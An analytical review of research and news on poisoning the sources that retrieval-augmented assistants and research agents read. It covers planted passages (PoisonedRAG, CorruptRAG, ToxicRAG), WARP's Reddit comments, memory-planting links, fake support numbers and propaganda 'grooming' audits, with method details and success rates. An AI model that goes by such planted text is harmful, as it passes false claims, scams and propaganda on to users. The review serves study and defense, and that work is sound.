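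These success rates depend heavily on the setup. The system fetched five passages and the attacker had planted five, so on Natural Questions about 96% of what the model read was false. When the system fetched more than five, it included genuine passages and the success rate fell. But the attack can also work when planted passages are a minority. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) repeated it on GPT-3.5-turbo, another old model, with 50 fetched passages and five planted ones. It succeeded on 67% of Natural Questions, 87% of HotpotQA and 64% of MS-MARCO questions. Accuracy fell from between 74% and 82% without the attack to between 13% and 33% with it.

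### A single passage

Planting five passages per question takes a lot of effort and is fairly easy to notice. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to one. Its attack, CorruptRAG, therefore has to make the assistant follow that passage over genuine ones in the same prompt.

The planted passage again begins with the question. It then mentions the accepted answer, says that the sources for it are outdated, and claims that newer data support the attacker's answer. The attacker has to know the accepted answer in advance, but can usually get it by asking the system.

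A plain false passage contradicts the accurate ones, and the model has to choose between them. CorruptRAG's passage also says the accepted answer is outdated, which makes accurate passages that repeat that answer look outdated too. Preferring the newer of two conflicting sources is usually sensible, and up-to-date information is one of the main reasons to connect a model to documents. But often the only evidence of which source is newer is the attacker's claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to models' tendency to trust recent information. The attack still worked when they deleted "outdated" or "latest", so it doesn't depend on a particular word.

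When limited to one poisoned passage per question, CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on four OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o-mini. The version of PoisonedRAG that has no access to the retriever succeeded 52% to 83% of the time under the same limit. The gap widened when the researchers supplied extra correct evidence. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%.

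CorruptRAG's passage contains no instruction, which makes it hard to detect. In one test, a language model checking for attacks caught 95% of planted passages that contained instructions to give a particular answer, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's.

The template's formulaic wording is an obvious weakness. In a second version of CorruptRAG, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose. This version is also meant to affect related questions that the attacker didn't specifically target.

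*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) develops the idea by having a language model write a story of up to about 220 words. The story acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly endorse the new one. In the paper's example, the question is who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*. The planted document says that earlier cast lists named Greg Wise, which is correct. It then describes newly catalogued studio contracts that supposedly revealed a labeling error, and says that several film archives now credit Hugh Grant. A second step checks whether a model that reads only this document gives the false answer, and revises the document if it doesn't.

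ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO questions, depending on the model. It beat the best of four rival attacks in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. Its leads were at most 11 percentage points, and they are uncertain because each figure comes from a single run and different attacks may have faced different questions. When Lu and colleagues ran ToxicRAG again on Natural Questions with nominally the same settings, its success rate on one model was 71% instead of 88%, a 17-point difference that is larger than any of its leads.

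The collections were also small. For Natural Questions, the system searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages alongside 100 planted ones, so nearly half the collection was false. The MS-MARCO test, with 9,139 genuine passages, is closer to real conditions and gave the lowest success rates. In a separate test, the researchers enlarged the HotpotQA collection to as many as 100,000 passages, and ToxicRAG's success rate varied less than that of CorruptRAG's template. All four target models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the study shows that the method works on small open models but provides little evidence about the leading assistants of late 2026.

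### The attacks under common conditions

Success rates from different studies are hard to compare because each study uses its own models, questions and rules. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks on the same system, with GPT-4o-mini writing the answers. Seven of the attacks are designed to make the system give a false answer the attacker chose, and the other six to make it refuse to answer.

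For the benchmark, the researchers also tested collections with more good evidence, adding either 5 or 30 correct passages for each target question. The table shows how often five of the attacks produced the attacker's chosen answer on Natural Questions.

| Attack | Original collection | 5 correct passages added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, retriever unknown | 62% | 11% | 3% |
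| PoisonedRAG, retriever known | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| Planted order to give the false answer | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 88% | 50% | 20% |

PoisonedRAG did much worse here than in its original study, mainly because GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the false passages, often failed to produce one that worked. When GPT-4.1 wrote them instead, the attack's success rate against the same model rose from 62% to 84%.

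Extra evidence weakened every attack, even though adding 30 passages for each of 100 questions enlarged the collection of 2.7 million by only about 0.1%. A larger collection isn't enough by itself, since PoisonedRAG still succeeded on at least 91% of questions when Zou and colleagues tried it on 21 million Wikipedia passages. Several genuine passages that closely match the question protect a system because they take places in the top five and give the model evidence against the false claim.

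However, the added passages were unusually good at this. GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the right answer, and each began with the target question, a technique the attacker also uses. Few real collections contain 30 such passages on any topic, and they are likely to contain the fewest on obscure questions, for which people most need a search.

CorruptRAG's prose version held up best. With 30 correct passages added, it still succeeded on 12% to 44% of questions, depending on which of the benchmark's five question sets was used. The template version did worse, largely because the system stopped fetching its passages. Judging by the retrieval scores, the benchmark allowed about five planted passages per question for CorruptRAG as well, so these figures don't show how well a single passage would have done.

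More elaborate RAG designs gave uneven protection. SuRe drafts several candidate answers and compares summaries of the evidence for each. It cut the success rate of CorruptRAG's template from 89% to 47%. Against IRCoT, which searches repeatedly until it has an answer, the template still succeeded 85% of the time.

FLARE did far better, at 4%. It has the model answer from memory first and searches only if the model assigned that answer a low probability. This avoids planted passages by retrieving fewer passages overall, so it also misses useful ones. With 30 correct passages added and PoisonedRAG running, FLARE answered 77% of questions correctly, compared with 89% for the basic system. It would also work poorly for questions about recent events or private files, where the model's memory is no use.

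The attacks also succeeded less often when the target question came at the end of a longer conversation. The system rewrote the question using what the user had said before, so it no longer matched the copy in the planted passage as closely. The success rate of CorruptRAG's template fell from 89% to 34%, and PoisonedRAG's fell from 62% to 44%.

In single-question tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted targeted attacks much better than the other models. But in the conversation tests, PoisonedRAG succeeded against it 39% of the time, which was typical of the seven models compared. All of these models date from spring 2025 or earlier.

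### When the documents disagree

Most of these attacks supply a false name or date. For medical questions and rumors, the evidence is often mixed even without an attacker. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo (Amirshahi, 2026), tested whether models weigh such evidence or mostly repeat the position of whatever documents they receive.

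The first of her two studies gave six models health questions along with documents of eight types. The questions came from collections in which experts had marked documents as helpful or harmful. With helpful documents, the models agreed with the established answer almost every time. Misleading documents written from scratch for the test could reduce agreement almost to zero, and were consistently more damaging than existing harmful pages. Tests that use only misinformation found on the web may therefore underestimate what a deliberate attacker could do.

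Amirshahi found that a single helpful document in an otherwise misleading set substantially improved the answers. This may be compatible with CorruptRAG, in which one false passage beats several honest ones. A helpful document may lead the model to use something it already learned in training, while CorruptRAG's passage is written specifically to discredit the other passages. Amirshahi also found that models were harder to mislead about COVID-19 than about general health, possibly because their training data contained much more about it.

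The second study asked five models to judge claims about COVID-19 and rumors reported in the news. When Amirshahi replaced supporting evidence with opposing evidence, the models frequently reversed their verdicts. Changing a verdict in response to new evidence can be reasonable, but it's a fault when the new document is unreliable and the model gives it as much weight as a good one. The models also struggled to keep a stable judgment when two documents conflicted, and their verdicts could depend on which document came first. This is harder to defend, because the order of the documents doesn't change the evidence.

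The models differed mainly when the documents were misleading. Nearly all of them did well with helpful documents, so a company that tests its system only on clean documents could easily choose a vulnerable model.

### Who can write to the collection?

Every attack in this section assumes that the attacker can add text to the collection before the system searches it. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether a given deployment allows this. That depends less on the model than on who can edit the sources and whether anyone checks new material before the system indexes it.

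The assumption is most plausible for sources that anyone can edit. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, from research on poisoned training data, that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. However, a bad edit must last until the system copies the page, and volunteers remove many bad edits before then. New edits don't affect a system that works from an old snapshot, but any false passage already in the snapshot stays there.

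Company wikis and shared drives are also exposed, because many employees can usually add files and few people review them. The attacker could be a dissatisfied employee or someone with a stolen password. If an assistant also indexes incoming email or support requests, any outsider can add to its collection by sending a message. A planted file might fail if the company has several good documents on the same subject, or if the assistant searches only files the person asking has permission to open.

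Anyone can publish a page on the open web, but an assistant won't necessarily find it. Commercial search engines use many signals besides resemblance to the question, so copying the question into a page may not rank it above established sites. The experiments in this section used research collections and simple retrievers, so they don't show how often poisoned pages succeed against deployed assistants.

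Outsiders have no obvious way to add poisoned documents to a closed, carefully edited collection, such as when a hospital's assistant searches only guidelines that its own staff have approved. Researchers have done little work on controls of this kind. Of the 56 defense papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, only four propose defenses that work mainly by protecting the collection itself, though most attacks begin there.

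## How do outsiders manipulate the answers of deployed assistants?

An assistant may never find a newly published page, so an outsider can do better by adding text to a page that assistants already read, such as a popular Reddit thread. This is one technique of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web content so that AI systems are more likely to find, summarize or cite it. Companies now sell GEO as a service, much like search engine optimization. It can be harmless or even useful, as when a hotel states its check-in times plainly so that an assistant can quote them. It becomes an attack when it misleads the assistant about who wrote something or whether it's true, as when someone disguises an advertisement as a customer's comment.

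### Pages that agents keep returning to

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied how much influence one such comment could have. A deep-research agent runs many web searches for one question and writes a report with citations. The searches vary from run to run, and an outsider can't know their wording in advance. This should make such an agent harder to attack than the systems in the PoisonedRAG experiments, where the attacker knew the question.

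However, differently worded searches often lead to the same few pages. The Cornell Tech researchers ran 176 questions through three open research systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions formed 11 clusters, each containing many wordings of one to three related requests, such as how to cancel Xfinity internet service. Eight sites where users post the content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages the systems retrieved. More than half of the pages from these eight sites came from Reddit.

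In at least 10 of the 11 clusters, each system fetched the same user-written page for two or more questions. OmniThink fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners. These figures don't apply to web searches in general, because Zhang and colleagues chose topics where people often rely on each other's advice and manipulation could be profitable. Even among these topics, the cluster on weight-loss supplements had almost no recurring user-written pages.

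Their attack, WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), has three stages:

1. In the reconnaissance stage, the attacker runs searches on a topic and notes which editable pages keep coming up.
2. The attacker then writes a short passage promoting a product or claim. It imitates the style of the page and is general enough to suit any question in the cluster.
3. Finally, the attacker posts the passage as a comment or an edit.

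None of this requires access to the agent, its model or the workings of the search engine.

### From a planted comment to a report

Posting fake recommendations on Reddit would have misled real people, so the researchers built a simulator that sits between the agent and the search engine. The agent runs real searches, and the simulator adds planted text to the agent's copy of a target page only if that page appears in the results. The planted text promoted things that don't exist, such as a restaurant called Sol Azteca and a dating app called SilverPath.

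In the main test, the agents saw only the snippet of about 25 words that accompanies each search result, because Reddit blocks the simple method these systems use to download full pages. The simulator added about 13 words to the snippet.

Let E be the event that the altered page reaches the agent, and M the event that the finished report names the planted entity. No report named the entity unless the altered page had reached the agent, so

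Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E].

The last term is the share of reports that name the entity among runs in which the altered page arrived. If the page reaches the agent in 60% of runs and 45% of the resulting reports name the entity, then 27% of all reports name it. With one altered page per cluster, the three systems produced these results:

| System | Runs in which the altered page reached the agent | Share of those reports that named the entity | Share of all reports that named it |
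|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| STORM | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 38% | 22% |

According to the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text, but this range comes from the third column of the table, which excludes every run that missed the altered page. The relevant range for a user who asks one of these questions is 22% to 37%. More reports, 34% to 61% of the total, cited the altered page, but a report can cite a page without repeating the advertisement on it.

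An attacker can get the entity named more often by altering more pages. With three altered pages instead of one, the share of all reports naming the entity rose to between 33% and 46%. Altering every retrieved page from one Reddit forum raised STORM's rate to 51%, but OmniThink's was 20%, even though altered pages reached it in 86% of runs. OmniThink includes only the passages that most closely match each part of its report, and Zhang and colleagues think this filtered out much of the planted text. Searching widely did not protect STORM, which retrieved the most pages per question and also received the altered page most often.

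Results also varied by topic. When STORM retrieved the altered page, it named an invented roadside-assistance company in every report but never named an invented cryptocurrency. Co-STORM named the company in 67% of reports and the cryptocurrency in 30%. The researchers suggest that models are less likely to accept an unknown currency. Some of these question clusters contain only 11 questions, so the exact percentages could easily change in another run.

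Longer planted text clearly worked better against Co-STORM and STORM, but not consistently against OmniThink. In the Xfinity cluster, eight planted words were usually enough to get the page cited, but Co-STORM then named the invented cancellation service in only 15% of reports and STORM in 43%. With about 21 words, those rates rose to 100% and 89%.

The main test assumes that the planted words appear in the snippet, but the search engine selects which part of a page to show and may leave out a new comment. A second test avoids this assumption by giving the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 planted words at the end. With three altered threads per cluster, between 18% and 31% of all reports named the entity, although the planted text was less than 4% of what the agents retrieved. This is better evidence than the main test that a real comment could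 work.

But a real comment would also have to stay up until the search engine indexed it, and the simulation had no moderators to delete it. The researchers chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which are a better guide than an outsider's searches. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old in 2026. A stronger model might be harder to fool, but the study did not test this.

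### Commercial agents and a test on supplements

Zhang and colleagues couldn't run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's research agents, so they could only count citations. Those agents search from the companies' own servers, where the simulator can't intercept the results, and the researchers considered it unethical to plant text on the live web.

Gemini Deep Research cited user-written pages in 623 of its 5,157 citations (12.1%). In every cluster of questions, it cited at least one such page for several questions, and it cited one video about canceling Xfinity for 19 of the 33 questions in one cluster. OpenAI Deep Research cited user-written pages in only 3 of its 748 citations, though it may have read others without citing them. Gemini therefore relies on pages that outsiders can influence, so Pr[E] may be substantial, but Pr[M | E] remains unknown for both products. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially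 Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* made a stronger claim, introducing the research as showing that short comments often manipulate the agents behind tools like ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

There is some evidence that marketers are already trying to manipulate assistants' answers. 404 Media reported that the Reddit forum r/biohackers had banned discussion of peptides because companies were posting so much fake content about them. The forum's moderator also described a thread in which an apparently ordinary person posted screenshots from a health app, asked for advice about cholesterol, and edited in a link to the app after others had replied. The moderator suspected the app's makers of writing the post and using bots for some of the comments. A Reddit spokesperson replied that the site has long removed manipulated content and will ask accounts it suspects of being automated to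 prove that a human runs them.

The Cornell researchers then ran a test on supplements, with 460 questions adapted from real Reddit posts. They chose substances with little or no good evidence of effectiveness. The planted text was a fictional user's story of switching to a supposedly better compound that didn't exist. It reached Co-STORM in 99 of the 460 runs, and 46 reports (10%) named the compound.

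The study's introduction describes this as recommending a fake compound 10% of the time, but the test only counted mentions of the compound's name. In the study's example, the report says only that some users switched to the compound for better results. That could still persuade a reader to look for it, and a seller could easily give the name to a real product.

### What happens without user-written pages?

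An agent could ignore sites that anyone can edit. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM by blocking eight user-written sites. The average number of pages retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, because the system didn't search for replacements. Another language model rated the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

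The researchers conclude that blocking degrades the reports, but the loss they measured is tiny. They argue that their measures miss much of the value of user-written pages because the ratings mainly reflect how well the model writes. This is plausible, since someone who wants to cancel a subscription may learn more from a frustrated customer than from the company's help page. But the researchers didn't measure this kind of loss, and for many questions an occasional weaker report may be acceptable if blocking keeps out planted advertisements. A fixed list of blocked sites would still miss smaller forums and hacked pages elsewhere.

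The tests of automatic detection were more discouraging. One common filter flags text to which a language model assigns a low probability, which works against attacks that insert garbled strings. But WARP's planted sentences were slightly more fluent than ordinary comments, so the filter would tend to remove genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

The researchers also measured how similar attacked reports were to clean reports on the same question, using a scale on which identical texts score 1. These pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89, while pairs of clean reports from the same cluster averaged 0.72 to 0.80. The comparison is uneven because the reports in each clean pair answered different questions and would naturally differ more. Still, one planted recommendation changes so little of a report that a check of its overall content is unlikely to detect it.

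A third option is to have a language model inspect each retrieved text for signs of manipulation. Checking only user-written pages would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers estimated these increases but did not measure how many planted comments the inspector would catch. That seems worth measuring for user-written pages, since checking them would add relatively few calls.

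### Links that write to an assistant's memory

An instruction saved in an assistant's memory can keep influencing its answers after a single click, whereas a planted comment has to reach the agent again for every new question. In February 2026, Microsoft described "Summarize with AI" buttons that are also designed to plant such an instruction, telling the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source.

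The buttons use a convenience feature of most major assistants, which lets a web address carry a prompt so that the link opens the assistant with the text already filled in. The assistant receives the prompt as if the user had typed it, so it may save the instruction alongside the user's real preferences.

Some of the 50 prompts that Microsoft found did more than ask for trust and tried to store whole advertisements in the assistant's memory, including lists of product features. One promoted a site whose address was easy to confuse with a well-known website's. Microsoft also warned that an assistant that trusts a whole site might also trust comments strangers leave there. That would combine memory poisoning with an attack like WARP, but Microsoft reported no such case.

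Microsoft counted attempts and also staged one demonstration with a fictional website, after which the assistant's saved memories listed the site as a trusted source. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the real links, how often assistants stored the instructions or whether any later recommendation changed. The count may be too low, because it came from links in email traffic and would miss a button that people only clicked on a web page.

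Victims can often find a planted memory, unlike a planted comment, because most assistants have a settings page where users can read and delete stored memories. Microsoft also gave companies search queries that look for links to assistants containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". These queries should catch the current buttons, but an attacker could avoid them by choosing other words.

### False support numbers

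The companies in Microsoft's sample were real businesses looking for customers, but fraudsters use similar methods to steal from people who ask an assistant for help. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) reported in September on a campaign called Dark Sourcery, in which scammers put false contact details for well-known companies in online posts, reviews, PDF files and imitation support pages written for search engines and AI systems to pick up. Someone who asks ChatGPT or Gemini how to change a flight may get the number of a fake call center. The operator offers to make the change, but asks for bank card details or charges far more than the airline would.

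Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) adds that thousands of new posts appear every day, including on government and university websites. The scammers write phone numbers with emojis and unusual characters that get past filters, but AI systems still read them as numbers. Removing a post doesn't always help, because archived copies can still supply the false number.

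The three Israeli researchers who uncovered the campaign detected scammers targeting 374 brands, including airlines, travel sites and banks. Neither news report gives the share of answers that contained a false number, so it is unclear how often the attacks succeeded.

According to Globes, Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers fell outside its program for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed their report because the results were "not reproducible", since answers vary from one query to the next. That isn't a strong reason to dismiss the problem. If a false number appears in one answer out of 20, a single retest will miss it 95% of the time, but about 50 of every 1,000 people who ask will still see it. A better report would have stated how often the false number appeared over many repeated queries. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said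 the problem wasn't their responsibility because nobody had broken into their systems.

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape described what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind, which also planted scam airline support numbers on hacked government and university sites. Gizmodo reported that the numbers had appeared in answers from Perplexity, an AI search service, and in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Scammers were therefore still using the method at least nine months after a public warning.

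GEO can also promote phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords or payment details. In August, *Хакеры взломали ИИ-поиск* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a new GEO method doubled the chance of such a page appearing in ChatGPT's answers. The number of people at risk depends on how often these pages appeared before, because a doubled chance can still be small.

### Protest and demonstration

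Some people plant falsehoods without trying to sell anything. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that coordinated groups once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Reddit's r/poison, a forum about corrupting the data that AI companies collect, started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August.

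TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the movement's aim as making AI companies' products useless, with a large risk of collateral damage. That damage includes harm to people who wanted the news and read a false death report. Protesters may have good reasons to object to companies taking their writing, but they are still attacking these readers. Marketing, fraud and state propaganda need people to believe them. A scammer's phone number, for example, has to be believable, but a protester can succeed with an absurd claim, which readers are more likely to doubt.

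Other attackers want to prove that an attack is possible. A BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a renowned hot dog eating champion, a title he had invented (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). Because this demonstration involved a live commercial product, it shows that a false claim can reach an ordinary user's answer, which the WARP simulation couldn't show. It also put a false statement in front of real people, which the Cornell researchers had refused to do.

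One success doesn't show how often the attack works, however. A made-up title for one journalist is also an unusually easy subject, because probably nothing else online contradicted it. An attacker would face much more competition on a question such as which painkiller is safe for children.

### Bad answers without a known attack

An assistant can also send people to scammers who did nothing to influence it. The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from about 151 brands and checked whether the answers included risky shops. Some of these shops impersonated existing or defunct retailers, and others sold imitations. Antipov (2026) reports a sample of 6,795 answers in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*.

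Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to Landymore. In answers that included one, the assistants recommended it 57% of the time, listed it without comment 34% of the time and warned the shopper only 9% of the time. Smaller brands were affected most, and questions about a brand's regional websites were especially likely to bring up risky shops.

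The test measured how well the assistants filter out scam shops. It didn't examine whether the shops' owners had written anything to influence an AI system, and a fake shop built only to deceive human visitors can still turn up in a search. The same uncertainty applies to TechSpot's *PSA* (2026), which reported that the scam-checking service Ask Silver had found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. A shopper loses the same money whether or not the shop targeted AI systems, but the remedies differ. A good list of known scam shops would prevent many of these errors, but it wouldn't catch a false phone number on a genuine university website.

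In an older test, the security company Netcraft asked chatbots using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models for the login pages of 50 brands. Help Net Security's *You can’t trust AI chatbots not to serve you phishing pages* reports that 34% of the web domains they suggested didn't belong to the brand. Most of these were unregistered or inactive, and the rest belonged to unrelated businesses. Models can invent addresses without any outside interference, but a scammer who learns which unregistered ones a model tends to suggest can register one and put up a fake login page for the assistant to send users to.

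## Do propaganda networks corrupt chatbot answers?

LLM grooming is publishing material in bulk so that language models learn it in training or retrieve it when they answer. A government that wants to change how people see a war can publish millions of articles and hope that AI systems pick some of them up, whereas marketers and scammers usually plant one product name or phone number. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* credits the term to the American Sunlight Project, a research group. Danet's *LLM Grooming* (2025) also includes both training and retrieval in its definition.

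The main suspected network is Pravda, a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow that copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them, and Resilience Media reports that the sites have no search function and scroll unreliably. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the network was really aimed at language models. But the sites might be just as poorly built if Pravda were a low-budget copying operation with no interest in AI.

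The rival explanation is data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets do not cover. When someone asks a chatbot about one of these topics, its search finds only poor sources, so the chatbot uses those. Both explanations can apply to the same answer. A propagandist can create a void by inventing an event, since no reliable outlet will have covered it.

### The 33% figure and the first test of it

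The debate began in March 2025 with a report from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories spread by the Pravda network and reported that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues objected in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, 2025) that NewsGuard had not released its full prompts or scoring rules. They also said that it had used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

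The researchers then ran their own test in April 2025 on ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five of their 13 questions came from NewsGuard. Three were about famous claims that journalists had widely debunked, such as that NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The other five used obscure details copied from Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers.

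Only 21 answers (5%) confirmed a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. The questions about famous claims produced no Pravda links. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would have produced links for every kind of question, and concluded that data voids were the more likely cause.

The low rates are good evidence that these chatbots rarely endorsed the claims, but the argument about causes is weaker. A campaign that works only where there are no competing sources would produce the same pattern. Alyukov and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely because the Pravda network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. However, mass copying will fill some gaps in coverage even if nobody targets them.

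Pravda links also explain few of the false answers. Only four answers cited one to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda, so those answers probably had some other cause, such as other websites, training data or hallucination.

### The 2026 audits

The British think tank Demos published the next large audit, *GEO for Geopolitics* by Miller, Perry and Devine, in July 2026. It studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the US and the EU have sanctioned it. According to Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts in English, French and German for models from five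 companies. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products.

Of about 3,000 answers, 16.6% served the operation's purpose by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. About 52% rejected or debunked the claim in some way.

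OpenAI replied that the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had since been retired and had been available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished its raw model from its finished assistant. The 16.6% figure may therefore not reflect what the public sees.

Miller and colleagues also argued that the foundation had set up its web pages for AI systems to read. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) writes that 98% of the pages they audited let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, replies that a standard WordPress plugin adds such a setting automatically, and that Demos's own release page has it. The blogger seems to be right that the setting is common, since it is also in the code of DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026), an investigation of Russian disinformation.

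In October, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reported much higher figures. The British nonprofit chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. It collected 128 answers on false or contested claims from each of two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

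One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Index, it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry but said it could find no independent confirmation. The researchers asked Mistral eight times, and it sometimes found no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as fact. If they asked every question eight times, the 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions.

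By far the largest audit is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), which NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published in November. It covers 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google AI Overviews. The share of answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state was 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian.

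The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these hostile citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as state-affiliated. The answers were still generally factual.

### Why the rates differ

The audits counted different things, so nobody can line up their headline figures as estimates of one quantity.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Share of answers |
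|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false Pravda stories | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 claims, mostly obscure | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues | 50 claims from a fake rights group | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims in data voids | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% (Claude), 71% (Mistral) |
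| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% (Russian), 9.8% (English), 4.0% (Latvian) |

Claude's cautious answer about Volnoye counts as a repetition in the Index's audit, but would not count as support for disinformation under the rules that Alyukov and colleagues used. The Index also reported that when Claude repeated a claim, it presented the claim as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. Multiplying these figures by each model's repetition rate shows that about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's presented the claim as true. Those shares are closer to the 5% and 16.6% that Alyukov and colleagues and the Demos researchers measured, though still higher.

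The choice of questions probably explains much of the remaining gap. The Index tested only data voids, so its 70% describes the worst topics rather than ordinary use. Leading questions also matter. In 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, tested four chatbots on the war in Ukraine. Almost a fifth of the answers cited Russian state-attributed sources, and such citations were more common when the question was biased in Russia's favor.

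ISD's and NATO's results on language seem to conflict, but ISD never tested Russian, the language in which the NATO researchers found the problem. ISD's audit used prompts in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and Riddle reports that the choice of language made only a marginal difference. An earlier Latvian test suggests how the problem arises in Russian. When asked in Russian about the Soviet occupation of the Baltic states, Grok drew on the propaganda portals RuBaltic and Baltnews, according to Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025).

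The NATO researchers found hostile sources most often on well-documented topics, which complicates the data-void explanation because those topics should not have a void. Perhaps a topic can have plenty of coverage in Latvian and English but little independent coverage in Russian, so an assistant that searches in the user's language will miss most of the good sources. The researchers themselves blame the way assistants retrieve sources in Russian.

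A model without web search cannot repeat a story newer than its training data, so the claims about Volnoye, which date from July 2026, almost certainly came from a search. Citations don't reliably show which sources a search used. The Index found that Claude searched in two ways, one of which left no citations, and had to judge Claude's sources from the text of its answers.

### What would show that a campaign caused the answers?

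A false answer that matches a propaganda article doesn't prove that the article caused it. The model may have learned the claim elsewhere or followed a leading question. If the answer links to the article, that doesn't prove anyone wrote the article for AI systems either. The best evidence would come from comparing answers to the same question with and without the campaign's material. Researchers can do this when they train their own models on poisoned text, but auditors of commercial assistants usually can't.

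On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it. If the accusation was new, the tools can't have learned it from older training data. This makes the case stronger evidence that an influence operation can change an answer than a percentage from any of the audits. It still isn't evidence of grooming, because the operation may have aimed the story at voters rather than at chatbots.

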